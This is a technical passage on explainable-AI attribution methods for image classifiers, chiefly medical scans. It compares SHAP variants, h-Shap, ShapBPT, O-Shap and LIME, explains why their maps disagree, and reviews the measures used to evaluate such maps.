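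DeepExplainer builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT. It runs the network on the scan and on a reference, then works backward from the score, comparing the two runs at every unit. Each unit's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is 3 for the scan and −1 for the reference, its output changes by 3 and its input by 4, so its multiplier is 0.75. DeepExplainer multiplies the multipliers along each path from the score back to a pixel, then adds the products for all the paths. It multiplies this sum by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the scan and the reference, and averages the results over all the references.

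For a simple unit with one input, the multiplier follows exactly from the Shapley value. Chaining the multipliers through the network is an approximation, because it treats the network as linear between the two images. The attributions still add up to the difference between the scores, so here too a correct total is not evidence that the attributions for individual pixels are correct.

GradientExplainer, the other gradient-based version in the shap package, estimates expected gradients. These extend the integrated gradients that Garreau and Mardaoui compared with LIME, by using many references instead of one. The attribution of pixel $u$ is

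$$\phi_u = \mathbb{E}_{r,\alpha}\left[(\xi_u - r_u)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\big(r + \alpha(\xi - r)\big)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is the scan, $r$ a random reference and $\alpha$ a random number between 0 and 1. The software mixes the scan with a reference, measures how strongly the score responds to each pixel of the mixture, and averages over many mixtures. All the pixels fade in together, whereas a Shapley value reveals them one at a time. The two can therefore differ when pixels interact.

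Both versions assign zero attribution to a pixel that has the same brightness in the scan and in every reference, however much the classifier relies on it. Maps of single pixels are also hard to read. On blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, Teneggi and colleagues found that the maps from both versions looked empty because the colored pixels were too small to see. Both versions also used more memory than the other methods in the comparison.

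### What "SHAP" means in a paper

| Version | Unit | What hides a region | Needs access to the network's internals | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Usually superpixels | Whatever the user programs | No | Often thousands of classifier runs |
| Partition explainer | Rectangles of varying size | Blur, inpainting or fixed pixel values | No | The user's budget, often 500 to 10,000 runs |
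| DeepExplainer | Pixels | Reference images | Yes | A forward and backward pass for each reference |
| GradientExplainer (expected gradients) | Pixels | Mixtures with reference images | Yes | One slope calculation for each sample, from 20 upward |

A paper that reports only "SHAP" may have used any of these versions, so a red spot might represent the Shapley value of a superpixel, an equal share of a rectangle's Owen value, or an estimate for one pixel. The brain MRI study by Blake and colleagues introduces SHAP as a method that scores superpixels, but the version it describes relies on Owen values, and the researchers note that its maps can't be finer than the smallest group of pixels. When a paper doesn't name the version, a reported blur size or evaluation budget suggests the Partition explainer, while a set of background images with pixel-level maps suggests a gradient-based version.

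### h-Shap and when a region can be discarded

Teneggi and colleagues designed h-Shap to find small lesions in large images with far fewer classifier runs. It divides the image into four quarters and calculates their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 runs. It then discards every quarter whose value is zero or below a chosen threshold and repeats the process on the others until the pieces reach a minimum size that the user sets.

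If $k$ of the $n$ smallest squares are relevant, this method takes at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ runs. With 64 squares and one lesion that fits inside one of them, it takes at most 48 runs, compared with 2,730 for all 64 rectangles in the Partition explainer. It needs fewer runs partly because it examines each quarter only with everything outside that quarter hidden.

Discarding a quarter is safe only if the classifier outputs 1 whenever at least one sign of the disease is visible and 0 otherwise, an assumption from multiple instance learning. A blood smear fits this assumption well, since a single infected cell means that the patient has malaria. When the assumption holds, h-Shap's values are exact, and all relevant squares share the credit equally.

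h-Shap can miss an enlarged heart. Suppose a classifier recognizes the condition by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, which requires several quarters of the image to be visible together. The quarters would get positive values in the first round, when h-Shap can show them together. In the next round, it hides everything outside one quarter, so the classifier can't make the comparison, the score stays at zero, and the search ends without marking any region. A quarter that contains evidence both for and against the disease could also drop out early. Squares that are too small also cause problems. When Teneggi and colleagues let them shrink to 5 by 5 pixels, much smaller than a blood cell, the classifier no longer recognized the pieces and the map deteriorated.

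The medical test of H-Shap used 1,328 photographs of blood smears. A network learned to detect whether a smear contained at least one trophozoite, a growth stage of the malaria parasite, and was right on more than 99% of test images. The researchers then compared the maps for 112 correctly flagged smears with boxes that experts had drawn around the cells. H-Shap's maps matched the boxes better than those of GradientExplainer, DeepExplainer and the Partition explainer, and it was 10 to 100 times as fast. Only Grad-CAM was faster, but its maps were less accurate. The results were similar for photographs of traffic lights and for artificial images in which the network looked for crosses.

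All three tasks satisfy the assumption almost by design, so the tests show how well h-Shap works when the assumption holds. They also measure localization, not faithfulness. The final map gives every surviving square the same positive attribution, so it can't show that one lesion mattered more than another or that a region lowered the score.

### ShapBPT and trees that follow the image

Rashid and colleagues kept the Partition explainer's Owen values and adaptive splitting but replaced its rectangles. Their method, ShapBPT, appeared at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference. It builds a binary partition tree from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the software repeatedly merges the two neighboring regions with the smallest value of

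$$\text{distance} = (\text{color range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where all three quantities describe the merged region, and the squared ranges of the color channels are added together. Regions of similar color merge first, the area term keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter term discourages ragged shapes. After the last merge, a single region covers the whole image. The explainer then starts from the top and undoes the merges one at a time, wherever the attribution is largest.

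ShapBPT may need fewer cuts to isolate an object. If it isolated the nodule in the earlier example after seven cuts instead of ten, reaching it would take 254 runs instead of 2,046. ShapBPT can also keep dividing regions, whereas LIME's superpixels are fixed once drawn. A nodule that merged with the surrounding lung is still somewhere in the tree, and the explainer can reach it if enough runs remain in the budget.

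Rashid and colleagues ran seven automated experiments comparing ShapBPT with the Partition explainer and LIME, each with 100, 500 and 1,000 classifier runs, and with gradient-based methods where these would work.

| Images | Number | What the maps explained |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 574 | ResNet-50, a convolutional network |
| The same photographs | 574 | An artificial score, the share of the object's pixels that is visible |
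| Everyday photographs | 621 | Swin, a vision transformer |
| Everyday photographs | 593 | ViT-Base, another vision transformer |
| Scenes with several objects | 274 | YOLO11, an object detector |
| Faces | 400 (the paper also gives 106 and 436) | A network that recognizes brown hair and eyeglasses |
| Hazelnuts, some with defects | 280 | The error map of a system that detects anomalies |

The evaluation of ShapBPT used four measures. Two track the model's score as pixels are revealed or removed in order of importance, and two use IoU to measure how well the map overlaps an outline of the object. Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT came first on all four, and with only 100 runs it beat most other methods. On ResNet-50, however, the Partition explainer was slightly better when pixels were revealed, and Grad-CAM came close to ShapBPT on the overlap measures.

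The artificial score gives the cleanest comparison of the two trees. It is linear, so Owen values and Shapley values are the same, and the correct map is the object in one uniform color. ShapBPT beat the Partition explainer at every budget, and the Partition explainer needed a much larger budget to reach similar results. But this score depends on the same outline that ShapBPT is designed to follow, and a real classifier's score may not.

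The comparison with LIME is less even because Rashid and colleagues gave LIME one superpixel for every five classifier runs, so with 1,000 runs it had to estimate 200 attributions. That is few runs for so many attributions, and LIME might have done better with fewer superpixels. The significance tests show only that the methods didn't all have the same average score, so they don't settle the comparison either.

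None of the seven experiments used medical scans. The hazelnut images come closest because they show fairly uniform objects with small defects, but they are in color. Color matters a lot to the tree. Removing it from the distance formula reduced the best overlap with the object by 24%, compared with 4% for removing the perimeter. On a radiograph, the tree has only brightness to use, so it may merge a faint nodule with the lung early. Isolating the nodule could then take as many cuts as it would with rectangles.

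### O-Shap

In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) build the tree from the classifier's responses. Their method first finds sharp edges in the image and treats each enclosed area as a segment. It then runs the classifier on each segment alone, with the rest of the image set to the mean color, and merges neighboring segments with similar scores. It repeats this until one segment covers the image, then calculates Owen values on the resulting tree.

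The purpose is to make the levels of the tree agree with each other. If the classifier recognizes a dog from a segment that shows only its face, it should also recognize a dog from any larger segment that contains the face. Zhou and colleagues point out that rectangles don't guarantee this, because a larger rectangle may add distracting background. They offer a proof that O-Shap's segments do, but they assume that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which need not be true of a neural network. Merging segments by their separate scores can also fail when two areas indicate disease only in combination. Both would score low on their own, so O-Shap could merge each of them with healthy tissue.

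As part of their case for O-Shap, Zhou and colleagues argue that the null player axiom is unsuitable for images because neighboring pixels can stand in for each other, so every pixel of an important area might get zero. This can't happen with exact Shapley values. If no pixel ever changed the score in any coalition, revealing the area pixel by pixel would never change it either, and the area wouldn't matter. Redundant pixels get small shares of the credit, which is a good reason to group them but doesn't make the axiom wrong.

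On everyday photographs with outlined objects, O-Shap's maps had an average IoU of 0.34 with the outlines, compared with 0.28 for a method labeled "SHAP" and 0.22 for h-Shap. On a measure that used bounding boxes, "SHAP" scored highest at 0.61, and O-Shap scored 0.47. It isn't clear which version "SHAP" refers to, because the paper lists the version with rectangles as a separate method.

Zhou and colleagues write that the computation "SHAP" requires grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but its running time rose only from 1.6 to 4.2 seconds when the images grew from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels. The version they timed must therefore have been an approximation, probably with a fixed budget. O-Shap's running time rose faster, from 0.3 to 3.2 seconds, but it was still quicker than "SHAP" at the largest size.

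Zhou and colleagues also applied O-Shap to brain MRI. In one example, the attributions from "SHAP" scatter across the brain, while O-Shap's concentrate on the tumor. They report no measurements for these scans, so it isn't clear which map is more faithful to the classifier.

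## Why LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same prediction

LIME and KernelSHAP can produce different maps for the same radiograph even when they use the same classifier, the same superpixels and the same replacement for hidden regions. They can differ even with so many altered copies of the image that chance no longer matters, because they summarize the same scores in different ways.

### The same regression with different weights

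Both methods fit a linear surrogate to the classifier's scores on partly hidden copies. With $v(S)$ again standing for the score when only the coalition $S$ is visible, both minimize

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Big(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Big)^2$$

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) identifies the weights $w(S)$ as the main difference between LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's surrogate must also match the scores of the fully hidden scan and the full scan, which *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes as two constraints on the regression. LIME's surrogate doesn't have to match any score exactly. LIME also adds a ridge penalty, but it hardly matters with 1,000 copies.

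With four superpixels, there are 16 possible copies:

| Superpixels visible | Number of copies | LIME's default weight for each | KernelSHAP's weight for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| 1 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | infinite |

LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, while KernelSHAP gives equally high weight to copies with few superpixels hidden and copies with few visible. With 64 superpixels, however, LIME's coin flips almost always hide about half of them, so copies with 24 to 40 hidden superpixels carry about 97% of the total weight in its regression. In KernelSHAP's regression, leaving out the two infinite weights, those copies carry only about 12%, while copies with at most three superpixels hidden or at most three visible carry about 40%. LIME would almost never draw copies with so few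 hidden or visible.

### One lesion in three superpixels

Suppose a scan has four superpixels. A, B and C cover one lesion, and D covers healthy tissue. The classifier outputs 0.9 if A, B and C are all visible and 0.1 otherwise.

SHAP reveals the superpixels one at a time and averages each one's effect on the score over all possible orders. The score rises by 0.8 when the last of the lesion's three pieces appears. Each piece comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.8/3 ≈ 0.267, and superpixel D gets zero.

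A regression that weights all 16 copies equally instead gives each superpixel its average score when visible minus the average score when it is hidden. When A is visible, B and C are both visible in a quarter of the copies, so the average score is 0.3. When A is hidden, the score is always 0.1. A therefore gets 0.2, as do B and C. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies this result as the Banzhaf value, which game theorists first used to measure voting power.

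LIME's default weights give a third answer:

| Calculation | A, B and C, each | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.267 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Regression with equal weights | 0.200 | 0 | 0.60 |
| LIME, default weights | 0.362 | 0.017 | 1.10 |

LIME's attributions add up to 1.10, although the score rises by only 0.80 between the fully hidden scan and the full one. LIME also gives D a small positive attribution even though the classifier ignores it. LIME weights each copy by how many superpixels it hides, which makes D's state slightly related to the states of the other three in the weighted data. Because the surrogate can't represent an all-or-nothing rule, giving D some of the attribution reduces its error a little. Both results are examples of a general point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), that LIME's weights do not satisfy the Shapley axioms.

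LIME's values also depend on how finely the software divides the healthy tissue. If the scan has 61 irrelevant superpixels instead of one, LIME gives A, B and C about 0.21 each and the rest almost exactly zero. SHAP still gives 0.267. LIME's value for the same lesion therefore goes from above SHAP's to below it, even though the lesion and the classifier are unchanged.

LIME's result lies between the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, which is the drop in score when one region is hidden from the full scan. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that LIME approaches the Banzhaf value as its bandwidth grows. Its experiments also suggest, but don't prove, that LIME approaches leave-one-out when the bandwidth is very narrow. Here, hiding any piece of the lesion lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, so leave-one-out is 0.8, while the Banzhaf value is 0.2. With four superpixels,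 the default weights put LIME partway between the two. With 64, nearly all the copies have about half their superpixels hidden and get similar weights, so LIME is close to the Banzhaf value.

### Larger lesions and redundant evidence

Garreau and Mardaoui studied the same kind of rule with a shape detector, a classifier that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They proved that if the shape falls across $p$ superpixels and the bandwidth is large, LIME gives each of them about $1/2^{p-1}$. Five LIME runs on a handwritten digit, each using 1,000 altered copies of the image, agreed with the exact version of this formula. SHAP would give each superpixel $1/p$.

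| Superpixels covering the lesion | LIME, each | SHAP, each | LIME, total | SHAP, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1 |

With 64 superpixels and the default bandwidth, LIME would give each superpixel 0.51, 0.26 and 0.07 for lesions covering two, three and five superpixels respectively, so the large-bandwidth formula is a good approximation. For a lesion covering ten superpixels, LIME would give each about 0.002 and SHAP would give each 0.1. Only about one random copy in 1,000 leaves all ten visible, so LIME would have almost no data on how the classifier responds to the complete lesion.

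LIME and SHAP can disagree about which region matters most. Suppose a lesion across five superpixels raises the score by 0.6, but only when all of it is visible, and a hospital's marker in a single superpixel raises it by 0.1. Both methods give the marker 0.10, but SHAP gives each lesion superpixel 0.12 and LIME gives each about 0.04. A reader would see the lesion first on the SHAP map but would suspect from the LIME map that the classifier uses the marker as a shortcut. Real classifiers rarely need every piece of a lesion, so the two methods will usually differ less than in this example.

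If instead any one piece of the lesion is enough, the score is 0.9 when A, B or C is visible and 0.1 when all three are hidden. SHAP again gives each piece 0.267, because the first piece to appear now adds the whole 0.8. LIME with equal sample weights again gives each piece 0.2. You can't tell from either result whether hiding one piece would drop the score to 0.1 or leave it at 0.9.

With four superpixels, LIME's default weights separate the two cases. Each piece of the redundant lesion gets 0.049, compared with 0.362 when the classifier needs all three, and D gets −0.005. This happens because LIME gives more weight to copies near the full scan, where another piece of the lesion is usually visible. With 64 superpixels, the figures are about 0.19 and 0.21, which are too close to tell the two kinds of lesion apart on a map.

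### When the two methods agree

LIME and KernelSHAP agree if the effects of the superpixels simply add up, as they do when a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values. The surrogate can then match every score exactly, so it doesn't matter how the regression weights the copies.

LIME and SHAP also nearly agree if superpixels interact only in pairs, so a clear disagreement requires interactions among three or more. Any set of scores on partly hidden copies can be written as a sum of all-or-nothing effects like the lesion's, some positive and some negative, each involving one or more superpixels. Both methods explain a sum by adding the explanations of its parts, so the table above also covers more complicated classifiers. Its rows for one and two superpixels are the same for both methods. In the earlier example of a patient with two effusions, LIME gave each about +0.24, and SHAP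 would give each exactly +0.24.

Such interactions can even make LIME and SHAP give a superpixel opposite signs. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.7 for pneumonia when everything is hidden. One superpixel contains a faint haze that adds 0.1. When that superpixel and four others are all visible, they show a normal lung, and the combination subtracts 0.6. SHAP gives the hazy superpixel $0.1-0.6/5=-0.02$, while LIME gives it about +0.06. SHAP's map would color it as evidence against pneumonia and LIME's as evidence for it, though both calculations are correct.

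*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares LIME and KernelSHAP explanations of a ResNet-18 network's predictions for 1,449 everyday photographs. Both methods used the same superpixels, which were regions that people had outlined in advance. The average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.90, and 92% of the top regions matched in both identity and sign. The outlines follow whole objects, so there were few regions to rank and few chances for three or more to interact. The two methods disagreed much more on news articles, where every word was a separate feature.

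### Differences that practice adds

Published comparisons rarely hold everything else fixed. Several other choices usually differ along with the regression weights:

- The regions may differ, for instance superpixels for LIME and rectangles for the Partition explainer.
- The replacements may differ too, such as the mean color for LIME and inpainting for SHAP.
- One map may explain the probability and the other the logit. Suppose three regions each add 2 to the logit, taking it from −3 to 3. Both methods then give each region +2. For the probability, SHAP gives each 0.30 and LIME about 0.34, because effects that add up on the logit scale don't add up on the probability scale.
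- The LIME map may leave out negative attributions while the SHAP map shows them in a second color. A region with −0.30 in both calculations would then be blank on one map and blue on the other.
- Gradient-based SHAP scores pixels, not regions. In the photograph experiments, two gradient methods that scored pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of only 0.001 with each other on the same network.

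LIME and SHAP can also disagree by chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that, on tabular data, LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. The study also converted ages into ranges and measured how much the prediction and age's attribution changed. The two changes correlated at 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP but only about 0.10 for LIME. One possible reason is that LIME's intercept can absorb a change in the prediction, while SHAP's attributions have to add up to the new total. LIME's random variation could also have hidden a real relationship, and the study couldn't separate these explanations.

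### Approximations of the classifier in different neighborhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put these differences into a general framework. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ on altered versions of an input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models allowed, $\xi$ is a random alteration, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighborhood, the distribution from which the alterations are drawn. They show that eight methods fit this description. LIME and KernelSHAP use the same linear models, squared error and on/off alterations, and differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$. Integrated gradients also fits, but with a different kind of alteration and error. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit, which suggests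 that DeepExplainer, a descendant of DeepLIFT, doesn't either.

The lesion in three superpixels shows what a neighborhood means in practice. The table gives the score that each surrogate predicts.

| Visible | Classifier | LIME's surrogate | SHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| A, B and D | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| A and D | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Nothing | 0.10 | −0.44 | 0.10 |

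SHAP's surrogate matches the classifier exactly when the scan is fully visible or fully hidden, but is far off when one piece of the lesion is hidden. LIME's surrogate is closer in that case but predicts an impossible probability of −0.44 for the fully hidden scan. Any linear surrogate, whatever its weights, misses at least one of the classifier's 16 scores by 0.27 or more.

Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no free lunch theorem. Even if an explanation fits the classifier well in one neighborhood, its largest error in some other neighborhood is at least as big as the largest error of the best simple model over all inputs. They conclude that looking for the best explanation makes no sense without first choosing a neighborhood.

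The choice of how to alter features also affects how methods perform in tests. On a network that predicted life expectancy from national statistics, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method had ranked lowest. LIME and KernelSHAP did best when the features were set to zero, while two gradient-based methods did best when random noise was added. Faithfulness tests that hide image regions therefore favor methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which also hide regions.

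The framework gives a radiologist no basis for choosing a neighborhood, though. LIME's neighborhood usually consists of chest images that are about half hidden, and KernelSHAP's includes many that are almost entirely hidden. A radiologist may instead want to know what the score would be without one nodule, which is a question about neither kind of image.

### What a disagreement implies about the maps

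LIME and SHAP can disagree without either map being wrong. The difference may come from sampling error, which the researcher can check by running each method several times. If LIME differs from SHAP no more than it differs between its own runs, sampling error is enough to explain the difference. If the difference persists when both methods use the same superpixels, replacement and score, it shows that several regions affect the score in combination. Both maps are then correct, but they measure different things. The researcher can learn more than either map shows by hiding the disputed regions, separately and together, and recording the scores.

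*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports a user study in which 25 participants compared pairs of explanations of a network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores. When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fit their intuition better. On a medical scan, choosing by intuition would favor the more plausible-looking map, even if the classifier relied on a shortcut.

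The choice of method can also change conclusions about classifiers. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) tested how much attribution maps of chest radiographs changed when they trained networks further. They used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM, instead of LIME and SHAP. InceptionV3's maps were more stable than DenseNet201's with LayerCAM (average IoU of 0.78 against 0.70), but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.64 against 0.69). Elangovan and Ting attribute the reversal to what the two methods calculate, not to measurement noise, and argue that any claim about stable explanations should name the method used.

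Agreement between LIME and SHAP does not prove that they are correct either, because both can miss the same effect. Han and colleagues give the example of a periodic function that is zero both at a feature's original value and at its replacement value. Methods that only switch the feature between these two values give it an attribution of zero, however much the function varies in between. Similarly, a classifier might respond to tissue of medium brightness but give the same score for a bright region and its dark replacement. LIME and SHAP would then both assign the region no effect, even though a moderate change in its brightness could alter the diagnosis.

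## How two explanations of the same scan are measured

Separate measures test whether a LIME map and a SHAP map resemble each other, whether they match the region that experts marked, and whether they predict how the classifier responds when the scan changes. Most of these measures require both maps to be in the same form, and the way a researcher converts them can determine which method scores better.

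### Putting two maps in the same form

LIME gives each superpixel one attribution, while gradient-based SHAP gives each pixel one. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) averaged the pixel attributions within each superpixel to benchmark pixel-based methods. The sum is more suitable for a comparison with LIME, because LIME's attribution describes the effect of the whole superpixel. Suppose a small superpixel has 100 pixels at +0.002 each and a large one has 1,000 pixels at +0.0005 each. The small one has the higher average, but the large one has the higher sum, +0.5 against +0.2.

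Researchers also have to decide whether to keep negative attributions, set them to zero or take their absolute values. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) took absolute values of SHAP attributions, so tissue that lowered the tumor score counted as much as tissue that raised it. This choice can matter a lot. In Blücher and colleagues' benchmark, it raised the faithfulness score of one simple gradient method from 0.05 to 0.19, on a scale where a random map gets 0.

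Normalization usually rescales a map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The order of the regions stays the same, but a map whose largest attribution is 0.002 then looks as intense as one whose largest is 0.4. If the attributions run from −0.3 to +0.3, an attribution of zero becomes 0.5. A cutoff of 0.3 on the rescaled map would then select regions that had no effect and some that lowered the score.

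Measures such as IoU compare selected regions, so they require a cutoff for which pixels count as selected. The cutoff can be a fixed value or a fixed share of the image, such as the top 10% of pixels. Otsu's method instead uses the cutoff that divides the map's values into two groups with as little variation as possible within each.

Which map scores higher can depend on the cutoff, the number of top-ranked superpixels counted. Suppose a scan has 100 equal superpixels, and the lesion covers 10 of them. Map A ranks five lesion superpixels first, followed mostly by healthy tissue. Map B ranks some healthy tissue near the top, but its top 20 superpixels include the whole lesion. Map A can then score higher with a cutoff of five, and Map B with a cutoff of 20.

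| Cutoff | Map A: lesion superpixels selected | Map A: IoU | Map B: lesion superpixels selected | Map B: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5 of 5 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.15 |
| Top 20% | 6 of 20 | 0.25 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 |

Repeating the comparison at several cutoffs takes little extra work. In da Silva's study, the explanation methods ranked in the same order whether the cutoff came from Otsu's method or was fixed at 0.3 or 0.7. But the study left out maps with fewer than 5% of their pixels above Otsu's cutoff. If one explanation method produces more such maps than another, their averages cover different sets of images.

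Rashid and colleagues avoided choosing a cutoff by calculating the IoU at every cutoff. They reported the highest value and the area under the curve,

$$\text{AU-IoU}=\int_0^1 \mathrm{IoU}(S_q, G)\,dq$$

where $S_q$ is the top share $q$ of the pixels and $G$ is the outlined region. The highest value is generous, because finding the best cutoff requires the outline, which nobody has for a new patient. The area depends on the size of the lesion. A map that ranks every lesion pixel first gets only 0.28 if the lesion covers 10% of the image, but 0.60 if it covers half.

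### Agreement between two maps

Let $A$ and $B$ be the regions that two maps select. The common overlap measures are

$$\text{top-}n\text{ overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{n},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where top-$n$ overlap applies when both regions contain $n$ pixels or superpixels. In that case it equals Dice. Dice is also $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the two always rank maps of one scan in the same order, and a paper that reports both has not tested its result twice.

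None of these measures is zero for unrelated maps. Two random regions that each cover 10% of an image share on average 10% of their pixels, or 1% of the image. Together they cover 19%, so their IoU is about 0.05. For random regions that each cover half of the image, the IoU is about 0.33. The chance level is also higher if both methods avoid the black background. If the body fills half of the scan and each map selects 10% of the scan at random within it, the maps share on average 20% of their selected pixels, and their IoU is about 0.11.

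Rank correlation compares the order of all $n$ regions instead of selecting some of them. Spearman's version uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of region $i$, while Kendall's counts the pairs of regions that the maps put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both rank correlations are 1 for identical orders and average 0 for unrelated ones. They give unimportant regions as much influence as important ones, which can hide agreement. In the earlier example with two effusions, 62 of the 64 superpixels had no effect on the score. If two maps both rank the effusions highest and order the other 62 superpixels by chance, Spearman's correlation averages only about 0.09.

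Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the lists. With $A_d$ and $B_d$ for the first $d$ entries of each list, it is

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how far down the lists the comparison goes. The average depth is $1/(1-p)$, or 10 entries for $p=0.9$ and 100 for $p=0.99$.

Pixel rankings become misleading when all the pixels in a superpixel have the same attribution, because the software then has to order them arbitrarily. The overlap between two maps' top pixels can then reflect how the software breaks ties rather than what the explanations show. Suppose two maps agree on the top superpixel, which has 1,600 pixels. They will share only about 6 of their top 100 pixels if the software orders tied pixels at random in each map, but all 100 if it goes row by row in both.

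Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan had this problem when they compared maps of mammograms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*. Their SHAP maps had one value per segment, and their LIME maps had only two values, depending on whether a pixel was in the top six superpixels. They used values of $p$ up to 0.99, which gives an average depth of 100, to allow for the ties. But the images had 51,529 pixels, so that depth may not reach past the first superpixel. The near-zero overlaps they found may therefore partly reflect how the software sorted the pixels.

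If 50 superpixels contain 50,000 pixels, a significance test on pixels treats 50 attributions as 50,000 independent measurements, so a chance resemblance between two explanations can look significant. Ranking superpixels instead of pixels avoids this problem and removes most of the ties in the ranking.

### Agreement with expert marks

The same overlap measures work for localization if $B$ is the region that experts outlined. A simpler test is the pointing game, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used alongside tests of faithfulness. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the experts' box, and the result is the share of maps that score a hit. LIME maps don't have a single highest point, because every pixel in the top superpixel is tied. If the software uses the superpixel's center, a map can miss a 10-pixel nodule that lies elsewhere in that superpixel.

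A classifier that relies on a shortcut should do badly on these measures. Suppose it recognizes effusions only by a hospital's marker in the corner of the radiograph. A faithful map highlights the marker, so its IoU with the fluid is 0 and it fails the pointing game. A map that highlights the fluid scores well but is wrong about what the classifier relies on. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a car by the road under it, where scoring against the box around the car penalizes the correct explanation. A low localization score alone therefore can't show whether the map or the classifier is bad.

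Even a classifier that doesn't rely on a shortcut may use evidence that experts don't outline. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly by the strokes missing on its left side, so a faithful map may highlight the blank space there. Experts also disagree about where a lesion ends, which limits the IoU we can expect from any map.

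### Faithfulness tests

The deletion test hides regions one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and records the classifier score after each step. The insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions in the same order. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the scan with the top $k$ of $n$ regions hidden, and $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$ the scan with only the top $k$ visible. The areas under the two curves are approximately

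$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}f(x^{(k)}),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}f(\tilde{x}^{(k)})$$

If the map ranks the regions well, the score falls quickly in the deletion test and rises quickly in the insertion test. Low values are therefore better for deletion, and high values are better for insertion.

Samek and colleagues had earlier proposed the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in the score over the first $K$ steps of deletion:

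$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

If the test continues until every region is hidden, AOPC equals the original score minus the deletion area. Samek and colleagues stopped after hiding 100 small squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared mainly about the most relevant regions. They filled each square with random values and repeated the process 10 times.

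In a simple example, a scan has four regions and a score of 0.9. Hiding region A lowers the score by 0.5, hiding B lowers it by 0.2, hiding C lowers it by 0.1, and hiding D has no effect. Deleting the regions in the correct order, from largest effect to smallest, gives scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for a deletion area of 0.34 and an AOPC of 0.56. The reverse order gives a deletion area of 0.66 and an AOPC of 0.24.

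These tests depend only on the order of the regions. A map with attributions of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 gets the same result as one with 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. Infidelity tests the values themselves. For a random set $H$ of hidden regions, it compares the sum of their attributions $\phi_i$ with the drop in the score:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_H\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in H}\phi_i-\big(f(x)-f(x_{\setminus H})\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

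where $x_{\setminus H}$ is the scan with those regions hidden. This is close to the squared error that LIME and KernelSHAP minimize, so the test can favor whichever method hides a similar share of the scan.

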